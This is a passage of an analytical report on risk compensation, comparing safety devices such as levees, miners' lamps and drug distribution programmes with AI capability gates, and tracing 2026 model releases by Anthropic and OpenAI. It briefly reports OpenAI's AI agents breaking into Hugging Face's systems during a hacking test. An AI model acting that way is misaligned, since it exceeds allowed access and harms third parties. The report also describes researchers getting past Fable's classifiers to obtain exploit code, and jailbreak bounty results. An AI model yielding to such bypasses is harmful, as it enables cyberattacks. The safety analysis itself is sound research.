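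*With a Little Help from My Friends* uses death records for 1999 to 2014 and reaches the opposite conclusion. States that adopted a naloxone law had 9 to 11 per cent fewer opioid-related deaths. Abouk, Pacula and Powell (2019) found that fatal overdoses eventually fell by about a third where pharmacists could supply naloxone on their own authority, but that weaker laws had no clear effect.

The rise in emergency visits is poor evidence of compensation, because someone whom naloxone saves may go to hospital instead of dying. A successful law could therefore increase visits even if nobody changed their behaviour. The thefts are harder to explain this way, though people who survive may go on stealing to pay for drugs.

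The arrival of fentanyl, an opioid far stronger than heroin, could also explain the Midwestern result. The drug was spreading through the illegal supply in the same years, and it reached some regions before others. Doleac and Mukherjee found suggestive evidence that naloxone access itself increased fentanyl use. But if fentanyl happened to arrive in the Midwest as states there were passing their laws, the laws would appear to have increased deaths even if they had no effect on behaviour.

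A law may also fail to reduce deaths because it put very little naloxone in people's hands. In that case the expected benefit was close to zero and the offset share is meaningless. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much protection the laws provided. Some drug users may well have taken more risks, but the evidence is too weak to show that naloxone laws caused a full offset, let alone a backfire.

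### Using the idea against safety measures

Politicians and campaigners have cited risk compensation to oppose measures that probably save lives. Maine's governor, Paul LePage, vetoed a naloxone bill and argued that such laws would encourage drug use, according to a research brief from the Cato Institute. His veto was later overturned, according to AJMC's *Naloxone access laws significantly prevented opioid deaths, report finds*. Opponents of bicycle helmet laws have also cited risk compensation, and some used Walker's overtaking study to argue for repeal. Mantzari and her co-authors concluded that the idea of risk compensation was a greater threat to public health than risk compensation itself, because the idea could delay useful protection.

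Slate's *The Insidious Idea About “Safety” That Keeps Putting Us in Danger* compares risk compensation to the argument that giving money to poor people only makes them poorer. It says the idea appeals to free-market campaigners because it lets them reject any safety rule without examining the evidence. Critics also complain that the idea persists however many tests it fails. In 2004, the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik objected that the theory can explain any finding, according to Masliah's *Risk Compensation* (2018).

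That objection applies to risk homeostasis, which assumes a target level of risk that no one has measured. But the claim that cyclists ride faster in helmets can be tested, and the best experiment did not support it. The misuse of an idea also doesn't show that it is false, and Munich taxi drivers do seem to have offset most of the benefit of anti-lock brakes.

Defenders of risk compensation are right that many of these studies could have missed a small or slow effect. The helmet experiments had a few dozen participants each, and most were too short for anyone to form new habits. But this matters less when deciding whether to adopt a safety measure. A study of 260,000 girls could also have missed an effect, but probably not one large enough to outweigh protection against cancer. Blocking a measure because of compensation requires evidence that the effect is large, and small studies that found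 no effect can't provide it.

### Hedlund's four conditions

In a lecture in 2000, the injury-prevention specialist James Hedlund proposed a way to judge in advance whether people will compensate. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, explains his four conditions. Compensation is unlikely unless all of them hold:

1. The measure is visible, so people know they have it.
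2. It affects them, by making a task easier or making them feel safer, for example.
3. They have a motive to change their behaviour.
4. They are free to change it, because nobody controls them closely.

The table applies the conditions to the cases above. The entries are judgements, and it is easier to make them fit when the results are already known.

| Measure and response | Visible | Affects the person | Motive | Free to change | Finding |
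|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helmet, riding faster | Yes | Somewhat | Weak | Yes | Little or none |
| HPV vaccine, riskier sex | Briefly | Little | Weak | Partly | None detected |
| PrEP, fewer condoms | Yes, often a daily pill | Strongly | Strong | Yes | Some, in the Australian study |
| Mask, standing closer | Yes | Somewhat | Weak | Yes | None to 4 centimetres |
| Mask, going out more | Yes | Somewhat | Strong | Depends on local rules | Some |
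| Naloxone, riskier drug use | If they know of it | Somewhat | Strong for some | Limited by addiction | Disputed |

Motive best distinguishes the cases where protection led people to take more risks from those where it didn't. People gain little by standing a few centimetres closer to a stranger, but many badly wanted to eat out again. Fear of the particular harm must also have been holding people back. Teenagers may have many reasons to have sex, but few were abstaining because they feared cervical cancer. PrEP, by contrast, removed a fear that had been changing people's behaviour every time they had sex.

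One result challenges the first condition. Hedlund's rule, as Gamble and Walker quote it, begins "If I don't know it's there". Yet their participants took more risks in a helmet they believed was only a camera mount. If that finding were reliable, people could compensate for protection they hadn't noticed. But the closest attempt to repeat it failed, so the condition is still a reasonable guide.

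The conditions are more useful for ruling out compensation than for predicting it. Most cyclists don't seem to ride faster when they wear a helmet, even though they know they are wearing it and can ride as fast as they like. The conditions also don't indicate how large the response will be, which determines whether the measure is still worth having.

An AI developer with a removable module meets all four conditions. It knows about the gate because it built it, and the gate reduces the harm it expects from a release. It earns revenue by releasing the model, and it can choose the date and the customers unless a law, a contract or a rule it can't easily drop restricts that choice. By Hedlund's test, such a developer is more likely to compensate than a cyclist, particularly if it was holding the model back for fear of misuse.

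One weakness of the analogy is that cyclists and patients usually get their protection from someone else, whereas a developer may build a gate because it has already decided to release the model. Gates would then coincide with releases even if they had no influence on the decision to release.

The health studies also average over many people, only some of whom respond. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and a single decision by one of them can change the exposure of millions of people. An average offset share for cyclists or patients is therefore a poor forecast of what any one company will do.

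Finally, Hedlund's conditions describe individuals, who may become bolder without noticing. A company can write down in advance what a gate must achieve before a release and have someone outside the sales team check the result, which could make the company more cautious than an individual. But setting a threshold could also make the response larger, because the company may go from no public access to full public access as soon as the gate meets it.

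## Weigh the evidence from organisations that adopted safety devices

A company that opens a gassy coal mine or builds houses behind a levee resembles an AI developer more closely than a driver does. It plans and budgets for its expansion and earns the revenue, while miners or residents bear much of the danger. It also tends to meet Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation, since it knows about the safety device and profits from expanding.

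These cases are historical, though, and nobody assigned safety lamps to mines at random. To show that a device increased exposure, we need evidence that the device worked as built, that exposure then grew, and that the device caused the growth, which is usually the hardest of the three to establish.

### Flood levees

A levee is a bank that keeps a river from flooding the land beside it. In the 1940s the geographer Gilbert White argued that such protection draws people onto flood plains, where they suffer heavy losses when a large enough flood comes. Researchers now call this the levee effect.

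Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared housebuilding before and after new levees with housebuilding in areas without levees. The levees raised the rate of residential building by more than 50 per cent. The effect shrank over time but lasted for decades.

Their method accounts for lasting differences between places, such as a pleasant view. It is less reliable where officials built a levee because they already expected growth, as may have happened in Natomas, a district of Sacramento. In *Scientists say levees can increase flood risk and long term damage* (CapRadio, 2016), the geologist Nicholas Pinter said the Natomas levee was built "for the purpose of encouraging construction". He said developers took the profits, while residents and taxpayers bear the long-term risk. Pinter supports levees around valuable existing districts, such as downtown Sacramento.

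Faster building doesn't necessarily mean larger losses. Suppose a flood plain has 1,000 homes, developers add 20 a year, and the river floods all of them once every 10 years on average. After 30 years there are 1,600 homes, and an average of 160 flood each year. The table shows what happens if a levee makes floods rarer but also leads developers to add 30 homes a year instead of 20 throughout the 30 years.

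| Levee | Homes flooded per year, building unchanged | Homes flooded per year, building up by half | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | – | – |
| Weak (a flood every 15 years) | 107 | 127 | 0.38 |
| Strong (a flood every 100 years) | 16 | 19 | 0.02 |

Extra building hardly matters behind a strong levee, unless nobody would have built on the land without it. In that case, every flooded home is an added loss. If 3,000 new homes were built behind a strong levee, an average of 30 would flood each year where none had before, even though the river now floods a tenth as often. The losses would also come all at once, after decades in which the levee seemed to have solved the problem.

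Levees can reduce average damage and still harm some people. According to UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*, levees in one district of the Mississippi system prevented $51 million of flood damage a year but raised the risk of damage for a third of the homes behind them. Levees can also reduce other protection. After accrediting a levee, the US federal government can redraw the flood map so that property owners behind the levee no longer have to buy flood insurance.

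Evidence from the US suggests that communities can limit the levee effect. Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) reports that flood plains have not taken an outsize share of new American housing since at least 2000, despite the appeal of living near water. This is consistent with Georgic and Klaiber, because levees could still attract building to particular flood plains while the country as a whole builds less on them.

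The evidence that levees increase building is much stronger than the evidence that they increase total losses. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* measured the levee effect as urban growth and acknowledged that a better definition would include the resulting risk. American flood losses have kept rising despite long-standing efforts to reduce them, as Longenecker notes in *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*. But losses also rise when homes become more valuable or storms become worse, so the national total can't show how much of the increase levees caused.

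### The miner's safety lamp

Coal seams release methane, which miners called firedamp, and a candle flame can ignite it. In 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys. Three years later, Humphry Davy and George Stephenson independently invented safety lamps. Davy surrounded the flame with fine wire gauze. Firedamp could burn inside the gauze, but the metal cooled the burning gas too much for the flame to spread outside.

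John Buddle, who managed several collieries in north-east England, used Davy's safety lamps daily for three months in 1816. He wrote to Davy that they had worked to his entire satisfaction (Thomas, 2015, *Sir Humphry Davy and the coal miners of the world*). Buddle saw from the beginning that a safer lamp would allow more mining, and in the same letter he praised an invention that would "prolong our supply of mineral coal".

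Thirteen years later, in *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee* (1829), he told a House of Lords committee that he believed the lamp had greatly reduced explosions of the kind he had described. But he said the average loss of life over 34 years had been "nearly about the same", with the lamp in use for scarcely half of that time. He attributed this to owners working dangerous mines that "we could not have possibly worked without it" and reopening old collieries.

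Buddle's account is unusually good evidence of cause, because he ran mines and understood the decisions he described, but it is weaker evidence about deaths. *Coal Mines Inspection*, a nineteenth-century history, quotes a parliamentary committee of 1835 that counted 447 deaths in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after it. The committee also blamed larger output and gassier seams, but it admitted it had failed to get accurate figures.

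Records of deaths probably improved around the time the lamp arrived. Owners had long discouraged inquiries into accidents, and inquests became common only from about 1814. Some of the apparent increase may therefore be deaths that would have gone uncounted a few years earlier.

Deaths were also rising before the lamp. The Pitt Rivers Museum notes that explosions became more common in the late eighteenth century as miners dug deeper. Spartacus Educational's *The Coal Industry in the 19th Century (Classroom Activity)* reproduces estimates that John Sykes made from newspaper reports of mining deaths in the north-east:

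| Years | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 1770–1784 | 47 |
| 1785–1799 | 170 |
| 1800–1814 | 323 |
| 1815–1829 | 587 |

Deaths rose 1.9-fold between the second and third periods. Another rise of that size would have brought them to about 614, close to the 587 that Sykes counted. On these figures the lamp barely changed the trend, which could mean that extra mining cancelled its benefit. But Sykes counted all fatal accidents, including ordinary ones that even a perfect lamp could not have prevented, and Buddle had written in 1813 that ordinary accidents did more harm than explosions.

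Deaths per ton of coal give a more favourable picture. In *Safety Underground* (2015), the historian Frank James reports that deaths per million tons in the north-east rose steeply until 1815 and then fell just as steeply. The decline then continued more slowly, except in 1844, when an explosion at Haswell colliery killed 95. James also agrees with Buddle about the expansion, saying that the lamps opened deeper seams with more firedamp. Mining could have become safer per ton while total deaths stayed the same or rose, because owners were digging much more coal.

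The offset share depends on what would have happened to deaths without the lamp. If deaths would have stayed level, the 1835 figures imply a share above 1. If owners would have dug deeper anyway, using the candles and feeble spark-making machines they had before, deaths might have been far higher, meaning the lamp saved many lives. We can't tell from the surviving figures which would have happened.

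A lamp that was safe in the mines of 1816 was also not necessarily safe in the better-ventilated mines that followed. Thomas explains that Davy knew a current of air moving at 6 to 7 feet a second could blow the flame against the gauze, heat the gauze and cause an explosion. In 1813 Buddle's standard air current moved at 3 feet a second and carried at most 7,200 cubic feet a minute. By 1829 he thought one of his collieries needed 18,000. That much air would have moved at 7.5 feet a second or more through a single passage of the same size, though Buddle may have slowed it by dividing it among several passages.

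Mine owners were slow to replace early safety lamps. Murray and Silvestre, in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, found that nearly all British safety lamps in 1868 were still variants of the earliest designs. These often went out in moving air, and a miner then had to walk up to three miles to a lamp shop or risk relighting the lamp where there might be gas. According to the Science Museum Group's *Safety lamp*, a later royal commission stressed that the old lamps, which many mines still used, were unsafe.

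Mining did eventually become safer, even as it expanded. Between 1850 and 1900, the risk of a fatal accident fell by 50 to 75 per cent in every major European coal-producing country that Murray and Silvestre studied except Prussia, while coal output grew sevenfold. They attribute much of the decline in risk to better lamps and ventilation. Those improvements came too late for miners in the 1820s. Owners also did not always have to pay for their accidents. After the Haswell explosion, the inquest jury's verdict of accident freed the owners from having to compensate the dead miners' families.

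### Medicines under restricted distribution

Some medicines are so dangerous that a regulator approves them only if the maker controls who receives them. These controls are the closest match to a capability gate, because the medicine might stay off the market without them.

Around 1960, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies whose mothers took it while pregnant. Few were American, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved the drug. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, but only under a programme that registered doctors, pharmacies and patients. Women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests, and pharmacies could supply only four weeks' treatment at a time.

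Use grew quickly, mostly because doctors began prescribing thalidomide for cancer. More than 100,000 patients registered within about six years. Uhl and colleagues (2006) reviewed the programme's pregnancy tests and found very few pregnancies, and doctors reported no baby with the drug's characteristic defects. In Brazil, where leprosy patients had received thalidomide under looser controls, babies were still being born with these defects long after the original disaster.

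The approval depended on the programme, so the programme clearly helped to widen legal use. But by the mid-1990s, American AIDS patients were already importing thalidomide through buyers' clubs, with no such checks. The programme probably replaced some of that riskier use as well as adding new patients.

Clozapine can help people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but it sometimes destroys the white blood cells that fight infection. After several patients died in Finland in 1975, the maker withdrew or restricted the drug in many countries. The FDA approved it in 1989 on condition that patients had a weekly blood test before collecting more.

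Honigfeld and colleagues (1998), in *Reducing clozapine-related morbidity and mortality*, followed 99,502 American patients over the first five years. Of these patients, 382 developed the blood disorder and 12 died of it. The researchers would have expected 995 cases and 149 deaths based on the rates seen before approval. Those earlier rates may have been too high, but the difference of 137 deaths is large enough to allow for considerable error.

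The blood tests probably saved many lives compared with unrestricted sale. Approving the drug still led to 12 deaths from the disorder that keeping it off the market would have prevented, but approval was worthwhile if the drug did enough good for the other patients.

By 2025 the programme, which had once made the drug available, was restricting access to it. The FDA stopped enforcing the programme in February and ended it in June. The agency said that the danger remained, but that the programme was no longer needed to keep the drug's benefits greater than its risks and that ending it would make treatment easier to get. Paperwork had sometimes caused patients to miss doses, even though the danger is highest in the first months of treatment. The FDA still recommends blood tests but no longer makes them a condition of getting the drug.

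Isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, has a less encouraging record. The FDA approved it in 1982 with warnings but no compulsory register, so the approval did not depend on a gate. The maker started a pregnancy-prevention programme in 1988, and prescriptions more than doubled between 1992 and 2000, increasingly for milder acne. The programme may have made doctors more comfortable with the drug, but advertising and growing experience with it could also explain the increase, and nobody has separated these causes.

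In 2006 the FDA introduced a much stricter system, iPLEDGE, which required registration and monthly pregnancy tests. Shin and colleagues (2011) found that patients of a Californian health system had 3.1 pregnancies per 1,000 courses of treatment before iPLEDGE and 2.7 after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Tkachenko and colleagues (2019) found a larger fall in national reports of pregnancies, from 768 in 2006 to between 218 and 310 a year after 2011. But those reports are incomplete, and the 2006 peak may partly reflect closer monitoring when iPLEDGE began.

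### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces across Europe. Members of Congress who visited the bases found that sometimes only one American sentry stood between a weapon and an allied aircraft crew. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962.

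Some American military officers opposed the locks because they feared a weapon might fail or take too long to arm in a war. Supporters saw the locks as a way to keep weapons ready and near the front without losing control of them. The locks may therefore have helped to preserve a risky deployment that Congress might otherwise have forced the government to reduce.

The number of American warheads in Europe then rose from roughly 3,000 in 1960 to about 7,000 by the end of the decade. NATO had agreed to build up the stockpile in 1957, before the locks existed, so the order of events gives no reason to think that most of the increase was compensation for the locks.

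Governments faced a similar question when they considered giving locks to other nuclear powers. One objection to helping Pakistan was that it might then keep its weapons assembled and ready instead of storing the parts separately. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) examines why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some countries and not others. Ding emphasises the complexity of the technology, because rivals can share a simple idea in conversation, but sharing a complex device requires their engineers to work closely together and reveal secrets. His cases therefore help explain why governments share locks, but they don't show that a country with locks disperses its weapons more widely.

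A lock also protects only if people use it properly. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, said that Strategic Air Command kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force later disputed this. If Blair was right, officials who relied on the locks had much less protection than they believed.

### Where the protection lasted

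The table separates what the evidence establishes in each case.

| Device | Worked as built | Exposure grew | Device caused the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levees | Usually, up to their design limit | Yes, in many places | Well supported for housebuilding |
| Safety lamp | Yes in still air, less reliably in strong currents | Yes | Yes for some mines, unknown for the industry |
| Thalidomide programme | Yes | Yes | Yes, for legal use |
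| Clozapine blood tests | Yes | Yes | Yes at first; later they limited use |
| Isotretinoin programmes | Partly | Yes in the 1990s | Not established |
| Coded locks | Disputed for some missiles | Yes in Europe | Not established |

The thalidomide and clozapine programmes kept their benefit even though they made wider use of the drugs possible. One reason is that every prescription required a check. The number of blood tests therefore rose in proportion to the number of clozapine patients, whereas a levee stays the same height however many people move in behind it.

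The results also depended on who the new users were. Only about one in twenty registered thalidomide patients was a woman who could become pregnant, because most were men or older women with cancer. Isotretinoin's users included many young women, and the programme relied on what they did between appointments. Similar gates can therefore have very different results if one product spreads mainly among people who were unlikely to suffer the harm.

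The drug makers also had to keep registers, which allowed regulators to see whether patients were being harmed and eventually to drop checks that were no longer worthwhile. Coal mine owners had discouraged inquests, and Parliament was still trying to count the deaths in mines twenty years after miners began using Davy's lamp.

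## Trace how a gate enters the decision to release a model

The makers of thalidomide and clozapine needed FDA approval, and the FDA decided which controls were good enough. AI companies mostly decide this for themselves. They publish safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the steps the company will take before releasing a model that has them. Those steps often include building a capability gate, so finishing the gate can allow the company to release a model it would otherwise withhold.

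### From threshold to permission

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company first published in 2023 and still applied in September 2026, has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also meet that standard during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

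OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a process that starts with staff reports on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews both reports and assesses the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. It advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

Anthropic's framework used to work in a similar way. Under the first version, the company committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* said "we may deploy" a model that has passed a threshold once the company has added the required safeguards and checked that the model doesn't need stronger ones.

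When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes regular reports explaining whether it believes the risks of its models are "justified by corresponding benefits". The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the same risk, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve.

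Under OpenAI's rule, a model stays off the market if its gate falls just short of the required standard, while a slightly better gate can lead to a release to the general public. Anthropic's current policy has no such threshold. Anthropic weighs a model's risks against its benefits, and a better gate lowers the risks in that comparison. The company makes the comparison itself and also earns the revenue from a release.

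Neither rule requires the company to compare the total harm if it releases the model with the total harm if it doesn't. OpenAI compares the residual risk with a standard, so a release can meet the standard and still increase total harm. Anthropic may accept some added harm in return for larger benefits. Its analysis of competitors comes closest to this comparison, but it covers what other companies would do, not what Anthropic would do without the gate.

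A removable knowledge module could satisfy a framework differently from a classifier. A classifier counts as the safeguard for a model that stays above the capability threshold, whereas deleting a virology module might take the model below the threshold, so the company would not need the safeguard. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy allowed deployment by either route. A company that deleted the module might never have to show that its model resists jailbreaks, so the decision to release it would depend entirely on how well the company had measured the knowledge that remained.

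### Mythos and Fable from April to November

Anthropic gave hacking as its main reason for withholding Claude Mythos Preview, but its policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, and none for hacking. It set the condition for a wider release in a separate statement in April, when it began giving vetted organisations the model under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said only that new safeguards had to reliably prevent misuse, which left the company to judge for itself when they did.

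Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* points out that within three months Anthropic went from finding no existing safeguard sufficient to releasing a public version. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for its existing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. They cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

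Fable's classifiers step in on most questions about biology and chemistry, as well as those about hacking. They also screen for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. In the more than 95 per cent of sessions where they didn't step in, Fable performed about as well as Mythos 5. The gate therefore left the model's abilities intact for almost all ordinary use, including uses with dangers it wasn't designed to detect.

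Before the launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. In over 1,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a short first round of testing.

The bounty result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out such jailbreaks. If testers found them at a steady average rate of one every 330 hours, they would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. After a public launch, attackers can spend far more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them take enough time and effort that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

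Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

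Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the bypass was. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. It said the Amazon technique had reached only this safety margin.

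If that is right, the episode provides little evidence about whether the gate would stop a serious attack, but it does show that a gate can influence a government's decision as well as a company's. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the remaining controls four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Fable became available to the public again on 1 July.

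Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the new classifier also interrupted more harmless coding work, so the gate became stricter for a time after the release. Later in the summer it became looser in some respects. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that Fable 5.1 would intervene 85 per cent less often on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60 per cent less often on cybersecurity. The founder of one company told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

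Fewer interventions could mean that the classifiers had become better at recognising harmless questions, which would not reduce safety, or that Anthropic had started allowing riskier questions in order to keep its customers. It isn't possible to tell which from the percentages alone, because they don't include the share of harmful requests that each version blocked.

Access to the version with fewer safeguards also grew. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that the model was available through the company's security product and would soon be part of its partners' tools. Any measure of exposure therefore has to include the vetted users of Mythos as well as the public users of Fable.

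On 9 November, Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together. In the spring, the public had waited two months longer than the first partners for a model of this class. Since June, Anthropic has released each new public version alongside the restricted one. An existing gate may therefore save more time on later releases than on the first, though Anthropic may also have had more computing power by then.

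### The case that the gate brought the release forward

Anthropic's statements are the most direct evidence that the gate led to an earlier release. The company said it wanted to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

A cruder gate can save time because separating dangerous virology from ordinary biology is slow, while sending nearly all biology questions to a weaker model is much easier. Anthropic could therefore launch before it had solved the harder problem, but biologists got a worse product. The earlier launch also brought forward every risk outside the blocked fields, though it did not necessarily weaken the protection against biological misuse.

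The company's staffing suggests the same thing. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A company would do this if the unfinished gate were delaying the launch, but it might also do it if it had already fixed the date and wanted the best gate it could build by then.

Researchers who develop gates expect a similar effect. Roland and colleagues hope that removable modules will let developers deploy capable models more broadly, and they suggest that a developer could delete the dangerous modules before publishing a model's weights. They present this as a benefit, and it may well be one. But no company has yet made such a release, so their paper is evidence only of what they hope developers will do.

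### The case that it did not

Anthropic might have released the model even without a gate. Its policy no longer contained a general promise to pause alone. The company promises to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors, but only for models that reach its threshold for automating AI research. A company that believes stopping alone can make the world less safe may not withhold its best product for long.

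Anthropic may also have had other reasons for restricting Mythos Preview in April. The model cost more than twice as much as Fable, so fewer customers would have bought it. Even in June, the company expected demand for Fable to be high and hard to predict. It planned to remove Fable from its ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed. If a shortage of chips was holding the model back, the gate cannot have brought the release forward by much. Some observers instead suspected a marketing motive. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, mentions the view that Anthropic stressed the danger to persuade people that it had the most powerful technology.

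On this reading, the gate slowed the release and made the product less useful. The public waited two months, engineers left other projects, and many harmless questions went to a weaker model. Fable also launched with a hidden restriction that made it worse at helping people build advanced AI. After protests, the company began telling users whenever this happened. If Anthropic would otherwise have sold the full model in April, the gate reduced exposure in every respect.

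Competitors could also have released a similar model. OpenAI had released one with comparable or greater hacking abilities by 10 September, three months after Fable. If Anthropic alone had lacked a gate and withheld its model, the public would still have had something similar by September at the latest.

But OpenAI's model had a gate too. If no company had been able to build one, OpenAI's framework would have blocked that release as well, at least on paper. The answer therefore depends on whether only Anthropic lacks a gate or every company does. If only Anthropic lacks one, competitors limit how much difference its gate makes. If no company had a gate, several might have waited, and the wait might have lasted until one of them gave up or a developer with looser rules caught up.

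Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to think about such a wait. In his model, people who cannot get a withheld AI model look for a substitute by stealing one, copying one or using a foreign one. Each group finds substitutes at a constant rate, so the share still without one after t years is

share without a substitute = exp(−rate × t)

His example rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders with fewer resources. For opportunistic attackers, such as petty criminals, the rate is close to zero because they rarely have another way to get the ability. The table shows what these rates imply.

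| Time withheld | Sophisticated attackers without a substitute | Defenders without a substitute | Opportunistic attackers without a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 79% | 84% | About 100% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% | About 100% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% | About 100% |

After two years, withholding the model would no longer stop most sophisticated attackers, but it would still stop nearly all opportunistic ones. It would also have delayed defenders more than the attackers they fear most. Commey assumed these rates, and he shows that either restriction or open release can be better depending on such numbers. Still, his results suggest that a gate adds the least protection where attackers already have good substitutes, and that a gate that stops only amateurs may preserve much of the protection of withholding.

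For Fable, Anthropic's behaviour in the spring is better evidence than its statements. The company kept the model from the public for two months, apparently giving up revenue, and released it when the safeguards were ready. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic would have released the model publicly in April without a gate. It doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the classifiers had still been failing in July, with OpenAI about to launch. The gate probably brought the public release forward, but perhaps only by a few months.

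### OpenAI's Astra and GPT-5.6

Under its framework, OpenAI first slowed the release of Astra and then permitted it. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

OpenAI was already moving more slowly because its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while taking a hacking test. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The new monitoring of its models also needed about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

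On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. It said the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, which it now believed "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". That wording closely follows the framework's rule. By 10 September, less than five weeks after the first warning, the model was on general release, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

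In OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell almost fivefold, before counting the classifiers and other safeguards around the model. But Astra is also better at hacking, so each successful request could do more damage. The test results alone can't show whether Astra's public release was less dangerous than Sol's.

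OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a trusted access programme called Daybreak Blue. Like Anthropic, OpenAI launched with a stricter gate than it wanted to keep. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to hacking. OpenAI plans to reduce these interruptions over time. A test done at launch may therefore overstate how much either company's gate protects six months later.

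OpenAI's framework did not allow it to release Astra without safeguards it considered sufficient. If OpenAI would have followed that rule, the gate made the release possible. But OpenAI wrote the framework, judged the safeguards and said in August that it would revise the framework. Because OpenAI could change the rule, it is weaker evidence of what the company would have done than a law would be. Competition may also have influenced the decision, because Anthropic released Fable 5.1 while OpenAI was still preparing Astra.

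GPT-5.6 is a different case because OpenAI at first limited its release at the US government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI rated the model High for hacking, one level below Astra. The request suggests that the company would otherwise have released the model more widely from the start. If so, the restriction reduced exposure while it lasted.

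### Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in an independent ranking in October while only selected users could try it, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The limited release could be a capability gate, but it could also be an ordinary trial of an unfinished product or a response to a shortage of chips. Carbon would be evidence about risk compensation only if the release was a capability gate. The restriction alone doesn't show what would have led Google to lift it.

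Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro raises the opposite problem, because its weights are public and nobody can restrict it any longer. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data before publishing the weights on 4 November.

If Moonshot would have published the weights anyway, the filtering reduced the danger by 9.5 percentage points on the hacking test described earlier. But the filtering helped make a model 48 points better at hacking than its predecessor publicly available if Moonshot would otherwise have kept an unfiltered model on its own servers. The first possibility is more likely because Commey describes the earlier Kimi K3 as a staged release of open weights, and a gate does less to encourage release at a company that already publishes its models.

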